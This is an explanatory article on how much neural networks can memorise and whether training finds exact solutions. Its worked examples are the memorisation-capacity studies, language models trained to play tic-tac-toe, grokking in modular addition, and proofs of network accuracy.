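Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with two layers and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on any n distinct inputs, where d is the number of values in each input. The network first combines the d values into a single number x, using weights that give every example a different x. The examples are then numbered in order of x. Hidden unit j outputs x − b_j when that is positive and zero otherwise, where the threshold b_j is just below the x of example j. Example 1 therefore activates only unit 1, example 2 activates units 1 and 2, and so on. The network's output is a weighted sum of the hidden units, and these weights can be chosen one at a time, because each new weight corrects one more example without changing the output on the earlier ones.

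Suppose three examples have x = 1, 2 and 3 and labels 1, 0 and 1, and the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The first weight has to be 2, since 2 × 0.5 = 1. On example 2 that weight alone would give 2 × 1.5 = 3, so the second weight has to be −6, which subtracts 6 × 0.5 = 3. On example 3 the first two weights together give 5 − 9 = −4, so the third weight has to be 10, which adds 10 × 0.5 = 5 and brings the output to 1.

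The construction uses d weights to compute x, plus n thresholds and n output weights. For the CIFAR-10 images, which the researchers cropped to 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, the total is 102,352, less than a tenth of the parameters in the smallest network they trained. This proves that a large enough network can store any finite table. It doesn't show that gradient descent would find these weights, because the proof gets them by solving equations. Storing the table also doesn't help with other inputs. The network in the example outputs 2 at x = 1.5, halfway between an input labelled 1 and an input labelled 0.

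Counting parameters can also be misleading, because the theorem allows each one to be any real number, with as many digits as necessary. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can store N labels with only about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. A million random yes/no labels would then need roughly a thousand parameters, each storing about a thousand bits. In practice a parameter has 16 or 32 bits, and a network trained by gradient descent uses only some of them for storage.

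### Capacity in bits

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured how many bits a trained model stores. They trained small language models on strings of 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from 2,048 possibilities. Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, each token carries 11 bits and each string carries 704.

A language model can compress a string to −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gives the string. A random string takes at least 704 bits on average if the model has no information about it. If a training string takes fewer, the parameters must contain information about that string. For example, a model that gives every correct token a probability of one half compresses the string to 64 bits, so it has memorised 640 bits. Random strings share no pattern, so none of this saving can come from generalisation.

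The researchers added up the savings over all the training strings, then repeated the experiment with more strings. Models with enough capacity memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total eventually stopped rising. The maximum was roughly proportional to the number of parameters, at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit parameters increased the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits did not store any data.

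Their model with 6.86 million parameters could memorise at most about 25 million bits, equal to some 36,000 complete strings. If it trained on 360,000 strings, it would still store about 25 million bits, or on average 70 of the 704 bits in each string. It could not reproduce them all, even though the data contain no errors. This approximation error appears on the training set itself. On the largest datasets, the total memorised fell below the limit, and Morris and colleagues expect that longer training would have raised that total.

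Language models are trained on far more text than this limit would let them memorise. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 29 billion bits. The unpredictable part of its training text comes to about 37 trillion bits, more than a thousand times as much, if we use the scaling-law floor of 1.69 nats (about 2.4 bits) per token. Such a model could not store its whole corpus even if the text contained no errors. When the researchers trained small models on real text, the models' loss on new text began to fall only after the data exceeded their capacity. One possible reason is that a full model has to share information between examples, which moves it from storing answers towards computing them.

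Later measurements mostly agree on the order of magnitude, but the exact figure varies. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, applied the same method to a model with 2.2 million parameters and found that the figure rose with longer training, from 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps to 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. They also tested adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. These stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained weight, depending on their size and place in the network.

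Basareh and colleagues used a stricter standard: a model had to recall every fact in its training set. Their facts had the form "Paris, capital of, France", with the last item chosen at random. The largest set had 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, and each fact carried 14 bits, for a total of 700,000. The smallest model that recalled all of them had about 320,000 parameters, so it stored about 2.2 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, fewer than 10,000 parameters would hold a best move for every position in tic-tac-toe.

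The researchers emphasise that the width of the network has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts. However, this result doesn't count the lists of numbers that represent the entities, which made up 99% of the parameters in the largest model. When they counted all the parameters, capacity levelled off at 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, close to the earlier estimate of 2 bits that Allen-Zhu and Li obtained using invented biographies. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate with the one from Morris and colleagues into a range of 2 to 4 bits.

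Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found a capacity well below this range, about 0.785 bits per parameter, in small transformers that had to store one random answer per question. The networks, tasks and training schedules differ between these experiments, so a bits-per-parameter figure describes a model together with its training. It is also a lower bound on what the parameters could hold, because gradient descent may miss parameter values that store more.

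### Whether training finds the weights

Zhang and colleagues had less success with ImageNet, a larger dataset with 1,000 classes. They gave its 1,281,167 training images random labels, and their network reached 95.20% accuracy on these labels, getting about 61,500 wrong. They had not tuned the settings for this task and thought that doing so might remove the remaining errors. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, when they added weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, AlexNet failed to learn the random labels at all, although the other three networks still learned them almost perfectly.

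Tuning made a large difference to Basareh and colleagues' results too. When they adjusted only the learning rate and batch size, as earlier researchers had done, the width needed to memorise N facts grew roughly as N^0.75. When they also tuned the weight decay and learning-rate schedule, it grew logarithmically. Training on random batches of facts caused sudden jumps in the loss, which they avoided by using the whole table at every step. With a poorer training procedure, the same network would have made errors on facts it had the capacity to memorise.

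These experiments also repeated each fact far more often than an ordinary corpus does. Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 repetitions. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. Exact storage in these experiments is therefore weak evidence that a language model will retain a birthday that its corpus mentions once.

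Training can find weights that store a finite table exactly, given enough parameters, repetition and tuning, but the experiments don't show that this works for every network and table. A network with spare capacity also won't necessarily use it to memorise. Song and Ye trained transformers on half of all the problems in a form of division, and some models with room to memorise the answers learned to solve the other half without delay.

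### Why memorising rare examples can reduce errors

Memorising random labels did not help Zhang's networks classify new images, but memorisation can help when the labels are correct. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that it is often necessary for the lowest possible error on new data. Photographs of birds, for example, fall into many subpopulations that differ in species, angle and background. Some are common, but many are rare and together make up a "long tail". Some subpopulations appear exactly once in a training set, like the birthdays that a corpus mentions once.

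Suppose the rest of the data gives no clue to the label of one such photograph. Storing its label will improve accuracy on photographs like it if they make up about 1/n of all future inputs, but gains nothing if none ever appear again. A learner that has seen only one example can't tell which case applies, so it has to store the label in both to avoid missing the useful ones.

Feldman measures memorisation by how much a model's accuracy on an example drops when that example is removed from the training data. If a model labels a photograph correctly in 95% of training runs that include it and 15% of those that leave it out, the memorisation score is 0.80. A label that the model could predict from other examples scores close to zero, however well the model fits it.

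In the simplest version of Feldman's model, all labels are correct and the same inputs can recur. The expected error then satisfies

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of inputs seen once that the model gets wrong)

Here τ is the average true frequency of an input that has appeared once in n examples. If α is the frequency of a randomly chosen input, then

τ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

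The factor α(1 − α)^(n−1) is proportional to the chance of seeing the input exactly once, so the ratio is an average over inputs weighted by that chance.

Feldman gives an example with 50,000 possible inputs and 50,000 training examples. The input frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common input is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are inputs that appear only once, and τ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally common classes, a model that guesses the labels of inputs it has seen once gets nine-tenths of them wrong, which adds about 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or 7 percentage points, to its error. Even the best learner has an estimation error of about 15%, because by Turing's estimate about 17% of future inputs will be new to it, and it can only guess their labels.

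The argument depends on several assumptions. The learner doesn't know in advance which inputs are common, and it can't predict the labels of many rare inputs from the rest of the data. Inputs with frequencies near 1/n must together make up a substantial share of the data; otherwise τ is negligible. To extend the result to photographs, which almost never recur exactly, Feldman also assumes that all members of a subpopulation have the same label and that learning one of them tends to give the right answer on the others. This would fail for birthdays, but it holds for methods that copy the label of the most similar example and for some linear models. It is plausible for deep networks, though Feldman does not prove it.

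Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory by training 2,000 networks on random subsets of ImageNet and comparing those trained on a given image with those that weren't. About 32% of the training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing all of these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing a random set of the same size. The difference is small, but the memorised images included mislabelled ones as well as unusual ones. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,641 pairs in which memorising one training image substantially improved accuracy on one test image, and in most pairs the two images looked alike. These pairs are more direct evidence for the theory, although they involved only about 3% of the test images.

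Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, penalised networks for memorising during training. They gave each image an extra random label, trained an additional output to predict it, and adjusted the network's internal features to make that prediction fail. Test accuracy rose by 1.5 points to 68.5% on ImageNet but fell on CIFAR-100, which has fewer images per class. The gain disappeared when they trained on small portions of ImageNet. On a version of ImageNet with many rare classes, the penalised network could no longer recognise those classes, as Feldman's argument predicts.

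The gain on full ImageNet is harder to interpret because the penalty moved some of the memorisation into earlier layers instead of removing it. Penalising every layer did not improve accuracy. The penalty helped considerably when the researchers corrupted some labels. Part of the harm people attribute to memorisation therefore comes from storing wrong labels, which perfect data would not contain.

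Memorised examples can help a network handle combinations that never occurred in training. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, trained networks to add the values of three images. Most of the images were handwritten digits, but some were other characters that each appeared only once. Networks that processed each image separately and then combined the results gave correct sums for new combinations containing two of these rare characters. Networks did much worse if strong weight decay had kept them from memorising the characters, or if they processed the three images as a single input.

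## Tic-tac-toe: every position labelled and every position checked

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to label every position correctly and then test a player on all of them. Two players, X and O, take turns filling the squares of a three-by-three grid, starting with X, and the first to get three in a row wins. Each of the nine squares is empty, X or O, so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 possible grids. Most of these can't occur in a game, because one player has too many marks or play has continued after a win. Fujita and Watanabe (2022), in *Information Compression and Performance Evaluation of Tic-Tac-Toe's Evaluation Function*, count 5,478 positions that can occur. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, divide these into 958 where the game is over and 4,520 where it is still in play.

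As in chess, irreducible error is zero. A lookup table with a best move for each of the 4,520 positions would never be wrong, but a network trained on the same table may not play as well.

### Labelling a position with minimax

Minimax finds the best move by working back from every possible ending. Take this position, with O to move:

| O | · | · |
|---|---|---|
| X | X | O |
| · | X | · |

X needs only the top middle square to complete the middle column. O has four possible moves, and X wins on the next turn after any of the three that leave that square open. If O takes the top middle, O has two squares of the top row and threatens to complete it. X has to block at the top right, because its other two replies lose. That gives X two squares of a diagonal, so O blocks at the bottom left, X fills the last square, and the game is a draw. The position is therefore worth a draw to O, and the top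 middle is its only correct label.

A computer can do this for every position in moments. Nagar and Tan used a slightly stricter version that gives higher scores to quicker wins and slower losses. A win for X scores 10 minus the number of moves it takes. Under this rule, a move that wins in three turns is an error if another move wins at once.

Labelling positions by sensible rules instead of minimax can put losing moves in the training data. Oltean (2004), in *New Evolutionary Computation Models and their Applications to Machine Learning*, describes a common rule of thumb: win if you can, block if you must, and otherwise occupy any square where the opponent could create two threats at once. When X holds two opposite corners and O holds the centre, X could create two threats from either remaining corner, so by this rule O should take one of them. X then has to block at the last corner, which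 creates two threats anyway, and O loses. O should have played an edge. The code in Hugging Face's *Train a Terrible Tic-Tac-Toe AI* (2024), a hobby tutorial that labels every unfilled board by similar rules, also picks the losing corner here. A network that learned those labels perfectly would make the same losing move because of its data.

### How large the table is

Naming one of nine squares takes log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, so storing a best move for each of the 4,520 positions takes about 14,300 bits. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter in small language models, and at that rate the moves would need roughly 4,000 parameters. This is an estimate, but Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with 2 × 4,520 + 9 = 9,049 weights of unlimited precision can represent a best move for every position.

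The figure of 4,000 is a rough upper estimate. All nine squares are available only on the first move, and in 222 of the positions just one square is empty. Naming one of the legal moves, instead of one of nine squares, takes about 7,800 bits in total. Many positions also have several best moves, and a network can store whichever is easiest.

A rotated or reflected board is still the same problem, so Nagar and Tan sort the 5,478 positions into 765 groups of equivalent boards. A network that treated the boards in each group as equivalent would need only one answer per group.

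Fujita and Watanabe tried compressing the game directly. They gave each position a value, the average result if both players moved at random from there, and stored the values in a table with one entry for each of the 19,683 grids. They then approximated this table by multiplying two smaller ones. The compressed version was 70% smaller and played about as well as the original over 500 games. However, it still contained 5,832 numbers, more than the number of positions that can occur, and 72% of the original table was zeros for impossible boards. The result is therefore weak evidence that possible positions share structure.

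### Three standards of correct play

People who report that a network has learned tic-tac-toe may mean any of three things:

- it rarely loses to opponents who move at random;
- it never loses, whatever the opponent does;
- it chooses a best move in every position.

A player can be unbeatable without finding the best move in every position, because its own moves keep it out of most of them. If it always opens in the centre, it never faces a position where the opponent has the centre. It can also miss wins, as long as it always gets at least a draw.

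Oltean produced players of exactly this kind by evolving formulas. The program began with a random population of 50, kept the candidates that lost least often, and altered and recombined them. Number the squares from 1 at the top left to 9 at the bottom right, and let p be 5 for a square with an X, −5 for one with an O and 2 for an empty one. One of the evolved formulas is then

F = p₃ + p₅ − p₈ − p₃p₆ − p₈p₉

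X plays the move that leads to the highest F. On an empty board, an X in the centre gives 2 + 5 − 2 − 4 − 4 = −3 and every other opening gives −6 or less, so X takes the centre. Oltean scored each formula by playing it, as X, against every possible sequence of replies and counting the losses, so a count of zero proves that the formula never loses when it moves first. F depends on only five of the nine squares, which is much better evidence of shared structure than the compressed table.

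The same formula sometimes makes a poor move. Suppose X has the centre and the top middle, and O has both top corners. X can win immediately by playing the bottom middle, but the formula gives that move −5 and the middle right 19, so it plays the middle right and misses the win. Oltean attributes this to the scoring, which penalised losses but gave no extra credit for winning.

A test on a sample of games can miss even outright losses. If a player loses one game in 10,000, the chance that a test of 1,000 games includes a loss is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The tester would need about 30,000 games to have a 95% chance of seeing a loss.

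In three-by-three tic-tac-toe, a tester can play every possible game against a player that always makes the same move in the same position, instead of relying on a sample. If that player is X, O has at most 8 × 6 × 4 × 2 = 384 sequences of replies. If it is O, X has at most 9 × 7 × 5 × 3 = 945 sequences of moves. Such an X player with any losing line will therefore lose, on average, at least one game in 384 to an opponent who moves at random. Losses can be much rarer on larger boards, or when the opponent seldom plays the moves that lead to them.

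*How to teach neural network not to lose?*, a hobbyist's post on a programming forum from February 2026, illustrates the problem on a larger board. Tavgen asked for help with networks for four-by-four tic-tac-toe. One network kept losing between 14 and 40 of every 10,000 games against random moves. Others lost between 0 and 10, and even a batch with no losses would not have shown that a network was unbeatable. This is only an anecdote, and the labels were far from perfect. Tavgen labelled every position in a game as good unless X went on to lose that game, so a bad position was labelled good whenever the random opponent failed to win from it.

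### Language models trained on minimax labels

Nagar and Tan used the strictest standard, which required a best move in every position, and their models fell well short of it. They started with three small, openly available language models already trained on general text, and trained them further: Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. The prompt gave the position, and the model reasoned in writing before naming its move.

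The researchers first tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the labelled answers, but the models repeated the prompt instead of answering. They then used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Legality, correct format and agreement with minimax each counted for a third of the score.

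Of the 5,478 positions, 4,382 went into training, 547 into validation and 549 into the final test. Each training run made three passes through the training positions. With the answer format forced on it, the untrained version of the largest model chose a best move 8.0% of the time, and the best trained version did so 75.6% of the time. When the task was only to make a legal move, a trained version did so every time.

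The split left a fifth of the positions out of training, so missing data might seem to explain the remaining errors. But the models made nearly as many errors on the positions that they had trained on:

| Model | How the positions were split | Best move on trained positions | Best move on held-out positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | At random | 78.7% | 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | By symmetry group | 72.9% | 71.9% |
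| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | At random | 43.0% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | By symmetry group | 36.5% | 36.3% |

In the first row, the model got about 930 positions wrong even though they were in its training set with correct labels. If it had done as well on the held-out positions as on the trained ones, its accuracy over all positions would have been only about 0.3 percentage points higher, so gaps in coverage explain very little of its error.

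When Nagar and Tan split the positions at random, every test position had a rotated or reflected version in the training set. They therefore made a second split that kept all versions of a position together, so that no version of a test position appeared in training. Accuracy was lower overall, but the gap between trained and held-out positions was still only about one percentage point. The models evidently learned patterns that carry over to new positions and lead to errors about as often there as on the trained ones.

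### What the accuracy figures count

The 77% accuracy overstates in some ways how well the largest model plays. The splits include the 958 finished games, where the model only has to recognise that play is over. It did this correctly 97.8% of the time at the first saved checkpoint. If that rate held to the end of training, its accuracy on trained positions with a move to make was about 75%.

The test is also easier when several moves tie for best. The model was right in 86.9% of positions with two or more best moves and in 62.1% of those with only one. In unfinished positions with at most two legal moves, a player who chooses at random is right 76.0% of the time, and the model was right 83.1% of the time. With five or more legal moves, a random player is right 39.2% of the time, and the model was right 63.6% of the time. Training therefore closed only about 30% of the gap between random and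 perfect play in the first group, and about 40% in the second.

The scoring is too harsh in one respect, because the labels prefer the fastest win and some of the model's errors would only have delayed a victory. Many others were serious, as complete games showed. Nagar and Tan had the model play 154 games against a range of opponents, including some of the leading commercial models. It made no illegal moves and chose a best move 77% of the time, but it lost 84 games. It drew all 16 games against one of the lighter commercial models, so a tester who used only that opponent might have concluded that the model never loses.

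The model's accuracy also fell from 73% to 44% when the researchers drew the board in characters instead of describing it in words. The best saved version's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 50.3% with drawn boards, and to 70.1% when the researchers replaced X and O with other symbols. The positions and the right answers were the same in every case. A training set can therefore contain every position in the game without covering every way to present it. This is a distribution shift, and a lookup table that stored descriptions in words would fail on drawings too.

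Another test compared the model's moves on boards that are rotations or reflections of each other. Turning a board by 90 degrees turns its best moves by 90 degrees, but the model's moves corresponded in only 56.7% of pairs from the symmetry groups it had trained on, and in 57.7% of pairs from groups it had not. Some of the mismatches may not be errors, because a perfect player could pick different moves where several are tied for best. Nagar and Tan therefore also looked at pairs in which each board has a single best move, so that a perfect player's moves would always correspond. The model's moves corresponded in 60.0% of the 857 such pairs from the trained groups, so it made at least one wrong move in the other 40%.

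### Signs of strategy inside the model

Nagar and Tan also tested whether the 1.5-billion-parameter model had learned to represent strategy internally. They trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to predict facts about the board from the model's internal activity. Probes identified whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed perfectly, both before and after the model's training. The probe for whether the player had a guaranteed win or needed to block did much worse, scoring 0.686 before the model's training and 0.684 after it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

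The researchers conclude that training made the model rely more on information in the prompt and did not teach it to look ahead. The evidence for the second claim is limited because the probes read the model's activity at the end of the prompt, before it had written any reasoning. They would miss any look-ahead in the reasoning itself.

The model's written reasoning also contains errors. In the position used above to explain minimax, O must block at the top middle. Nagar and Tan report that the model wrote that the board was full and then chose the bottom left, which lets X win immediately. Their example of apparent planning is not evidence of planning, because any legal move would have counted as correct. The model reasoned that O could force a win and chose a move that minimax accepts, but O had only two legal moves, and X wins after either.

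### Networks that do not lose

Much smaller networks have done better, though by the easier standard of not losing. *Reimplementing Fogel's Tic-Tac-Toe Paper* (Skycak, 2022) describes an experiment that David Fogel published in 1993. Fogel's networks had nine inputs, one to ten hidden units, and nine outputs, so the largest had 199 weights. The program ruled out illegal moves by ignoring the outputs for occupied squares, and played the open square with the highest output.

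Fogel found the weights by evolution, without gradient descent or labelled positions. In each generation, 50 networks produced 50 slightly altered copies. Each of the 100 networks then played 32 games, always moving first, against a strong program that made a random move 10% of the time. A win earned 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The networks whose scores compared best with those of the others survived.

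According to Oltean, the best network after 800 generations could play perfectly, always winning or drawing. The games used to select networks could not have established this on their own, because a network that loses 2% of its games has about an even chance of playing 32 without a loss. Oltean ran a much stronger check, against every possible reply, but on a formula rather than a network.

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making and control with diffractive optical networks*, did run an exhaustive check on a network. Theirs computes with light. Each layer alters a beam as it passes, and the brightest of nine regions on a detector indicates the move. The researchers first trained an ordinary neural network by having it play against itself, then trained the optical network to reproduce its moves. In a simulation, they tested the result on every game that could arise, given that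 their player always follows the same policy:

| Network plays as | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost | Ended by an illegal move | Won or drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 87 | 81 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| O | 583 | 454 | 74 | 21 | 34 | 90.56% |

The percentages are shares of games and do not measure how often the network chose a best move. The network was unbeatable as X but failed in 55 of 583 games as O.

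Those failures may be approximation error. Going from two layers to three improved the results considerably, but adding more made no noticeable difference. Qiu and colleagues suggest that their type of network is bad at telling very similar positions apart. That is plausible, but a training procedure that got stuck would produce the same pattern.

None of these experiments shows a trained network choosing a best move in all 4,520 positions. Training can probably produce such a network, because Zhang and colleagues used ordinary gradient descent to train networks that reproduced 50,000 random labels without a mistake. The tic-tac-toe table has less than a tenth as many entries, and they follow a rule.

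### Every game but no best moves

Complete and accurate data can still lack the answers a player needs. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 2.68 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. The games included every legal move, good or bad, with no indication of which moves were best.

To turn this predictor into a player, the researchers had it continue each game as though its side were going to win. They then tested it against an opponent that moved at random, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. It averaged 0.71 when it moved first and 0.62 when it moved second. After two rounds of further training on its own games, the averages rose to 0.83 and 0.68, so the original player was clearly not perfect.

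Douglas and colleagues explain the weakness with a simpler game. A player chooses a heart or a diamond three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and all other sequences lose. The best plan is to choose three diamonds.

Now suppose the training data come from players who choose at random. Half of them start with a heart, and half of those win, which is a quarter of all players. The other half start with a diamond, and a quarter of those win by choosing two more diamonds, which is an eighth of all players. Two-thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart. If the input specifies that the player will win, a model that predicts this data perfectly will start with a heart two-thirds of the time. It chooses the first move as if a random player were going to make the next two.

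More data of the same kind would not help, because the model's predictions are already correct. Training the model on its own games improves its play, because the later moves in those games are better and a diamond becomes a more promising start. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this process leads to optimal play in the limit, as long as the first model gives every move a nonzero probability.

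The usual decomposition of error does not cover this failure, because it assumes that training and testing use the same loss. Here the model was trained for accurate prediction but tested on winning. Minimax labels remove the mismatch by making the best move the prediction target.

### What a failure can be blamed on

Chance in the game, wrong labels and missing positions can't explain the errors that Nagar and Tan's largest model made on trained positions. A shortage of parameters is not a credible explanation either. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 1.5 billion parameters could store about 5.4 billion bits, nearly 400,000 times the 14,300 bits in the table. Even if its knowledge of language takes up most of that space, the table is a tiny addition.

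The remaining source is the training, so these errors are mostly optimisation error. Several features of the method could have contributed. The model made only three passes through the positions, compared with the 100 or 1,000 in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. GRPO trains the model by comparing its answers to the same prompt, so if every answer to a hard position is equally wrong, the model learns nothing from that position. The model also reasons in writing before it moves and can misread the board along the way, as it did when it described an open board as full. Nagar and Tan did not test these explanations separately.

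Their experiment is good evidence that a model with ample capacity can be trained on the right answer to a question and still get it wrong afterwards. It is poor evidence that networks can't learn tic-tac-toe from perfect labels, because the one attempt to train directly on the labelled answers failed before it produced usable moves, and a longer run or a different method might have removed the errors.

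Errors on held-out positions may also come from estimation error, and errors on boards in an unfamiliar format may come from distribution shift. Testing the model on its training positions, in the training format, rules out both explanations. For tic-tac-toe, this takes only a few thousand questions.

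## Addition: learning the rule or storing the answers

Addition follows a short, exact rule, but a network trained on a sample of sums may store the answers instead of learning the rule, even if every answer is correct. Researchers have studied this most closely in modular addition, where totals wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and 113 is subtracted from any total above 112, so 60 + 70 gives 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs, few enough to test a network on every one.

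### Errors that vanish late in training

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on parts of tables like this one. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network was not told which numbers were neighbours. Trained on half of the table for division modulo 97, a network got almost all its training examples right within 1,000 steps. It improved little on the other half until about step 100,000, and got nearly all of it right only close to step 1,000,000. The researchers called this late improvement "grokking". A tester who stopped after 10,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

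Networks took much longer to generalise when they had fewer examples. In a table of permutations, when the training data made up 25% to 30% of the table, removing another 1% lengthened the median time by 40% to 50%. For one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even networks that trained on 95% of the table stored their examples without finding the pattern. Power and colleagues stopped these runs at 100,000 steps, so longer training might have helped.

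Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer to do addition modulo 113 on 30% of the possible pairs (about 3,830) and tested it on the rest (about 8,940). The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the test pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%.

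### Adding by rotation

The trained network places each number on a circle and adds the angles, rather than adding the numbers and subtracting 113. For a chosen frequency k, the number a sits at a × k/113 of a full turn, ignoring whole turns. For 60 + 70 with k = 14, the number 60 sits at 49/113 of a turn, because 60 × 14 = 7 × 113 + 49. By the same calculation, 70 sits at 76/113. The two angles add up to 125/113, which is one whole turn plus 12/113. The right answer, 17, also sits at 12/113, because 17 × 14 = 2 × 113 + 12.

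The network then scores every possible answer c by how closely its position matches that of the sum:

score = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The right answer scores 1, the maximum, but with only one frequency, some wrong answers come very close. For k = 14, the answer 25 is 1/113 of a turn away from 17 and scores 0.998. For k = 35, however, 25 lies almost opposite 17 and scores −0.990. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the scores. If all five count equally, 17 gets a total of 5 and 25 gets about 1.4.

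To compute these scores, the network gets the sine and cosine of each number's angle from its parameters, and its layers combine them using trigonometric identities such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network's output. Removing the five frequencies left the network no better than chance, while removing everything else cut its loss by 70%, so the other components had only been adding noise.

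They also used the five frequencies to track the procedure as it formed. In the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the rotation procedure took shape, although accuracy on other pairs stayed low. The memorised answers then faded, and by about pass 14,000 the errors had gone. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to interference from the memorised answers, which lasts until the general procedure is strong enough to compete with them.

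Weight decay, the penalty on large parameters, drives this change. Rotation and storing thousands of separate answers both fit the training pairs, but rotation does so with smaller weights. Once the training loss is close to zero, the penalty becomes the main influence on the weights and moves the network towards rotation. The networks of Nanda and colleagues never generalised without weight decay or a similar restraint. Power and colleagues had trained their division network without weight decay, so it isn't always necessary, but in their other experiments it more than halved the number of examples a network needed.

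Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, give a more general explanation based on the overall size of the weights. Training loss stays low once the weights are large enough, but test loss is low only when their size is in a middle range. A network can therefore fit its training data with weights too large to generalise. They used this explanation to produce grokking in tasks with images, text and molecules, and to eliminate it in arithmetic.

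Even networks that generalise can use different procedures. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues found two in transformers trained on modular addition. They named one "Clock", because it resembles reading a clock, and the other "Pizza". Both produce the same correct answers, so perfect labels can't favour either.

### What a complete check establishes

Running a network on all 12,769 pairs gives an exact count of its errors, whatever method it uses. The method can't be inferred from the count, because a lookup table would also get every pair right. The result holds only for those weights and the conditions of the check.

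As in tic-tac-toe, a complete check can find errors that random tests miss. Zhechev and Walas (2026), in *NCPU*, trained grids of cells to add binary numbers. Every cell follows the same learned rule and responds only to nearby cells, so information travels across the grid step by step. In all ten training runs, the 8-bit adders reached 100% accuracy on random inputs. The researchers then retrained two of them and tested all 65,536 input pairs. One adder got 7 wrong and the other got 6 wrong. A random test of 1,000 pairs would miss all seven of the first adder's errors about 90% of the time.

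Smaller adders did better. Of 13 that added 4-bit numbers, 11 were right on all 256 pairs, and the other two missed one pair each. Gradient descent can therefore produce an exactly correct adder, at least at this size. But the researchers read these answers after 128 steps of the rule. When they ran four models for 1,024 steps, three had stopped giving the correct answer for most pairs by step 256.

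### A proof in place of a check

Checking every input soon becomes too slow, but a proof based on how the network works can take much less computation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried such proofs on 151 small transformers, trained from different random starting points to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy, or about 13,000 errors per network across the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

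A brute-force proof runs the network on every input. The shorter proofs use two facts about how the network works. The attention it gives a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in size, so the largest number dominates. The network then copies whatever it attends to.

Suppose the input is 5, 9, 30, 12. The network takes a weighted average of the four numbers' contributions. Gross and colleagues proved that the network is right on this input if it is right on every input that ends in 12, includes 30, and otherwise contains only 30, 12 and either 5 or 9. It is therefore enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers, so the number of cases grows with the cube of the range of numbers instead of the fourth power. Even shorter proofs also group many of the smaller numbers together and assume the worst case for each group.

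| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Shorter proof that uses more of the mechanism | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks are the same in every row, so a lower guarantee means only that the proof leaves more inputs unsettled. The second proof allows for nearly 790,000 errors, about sixty times as many as the networks made.

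The short proofs give loose guarantees because they replace parts of the network with simpler approximations and assume that whatever the approximations leave out does as much harm as possible. Small gaps in several parts multiply into a large one, and in the crudest versions the guarantee fell almost to zero. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why these small errors do not build up in practice. Their method works best when the network's mechanism is close to a simple rule, and they have shown it only for networks with a single attention layer.

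### Long numbers and rare carries

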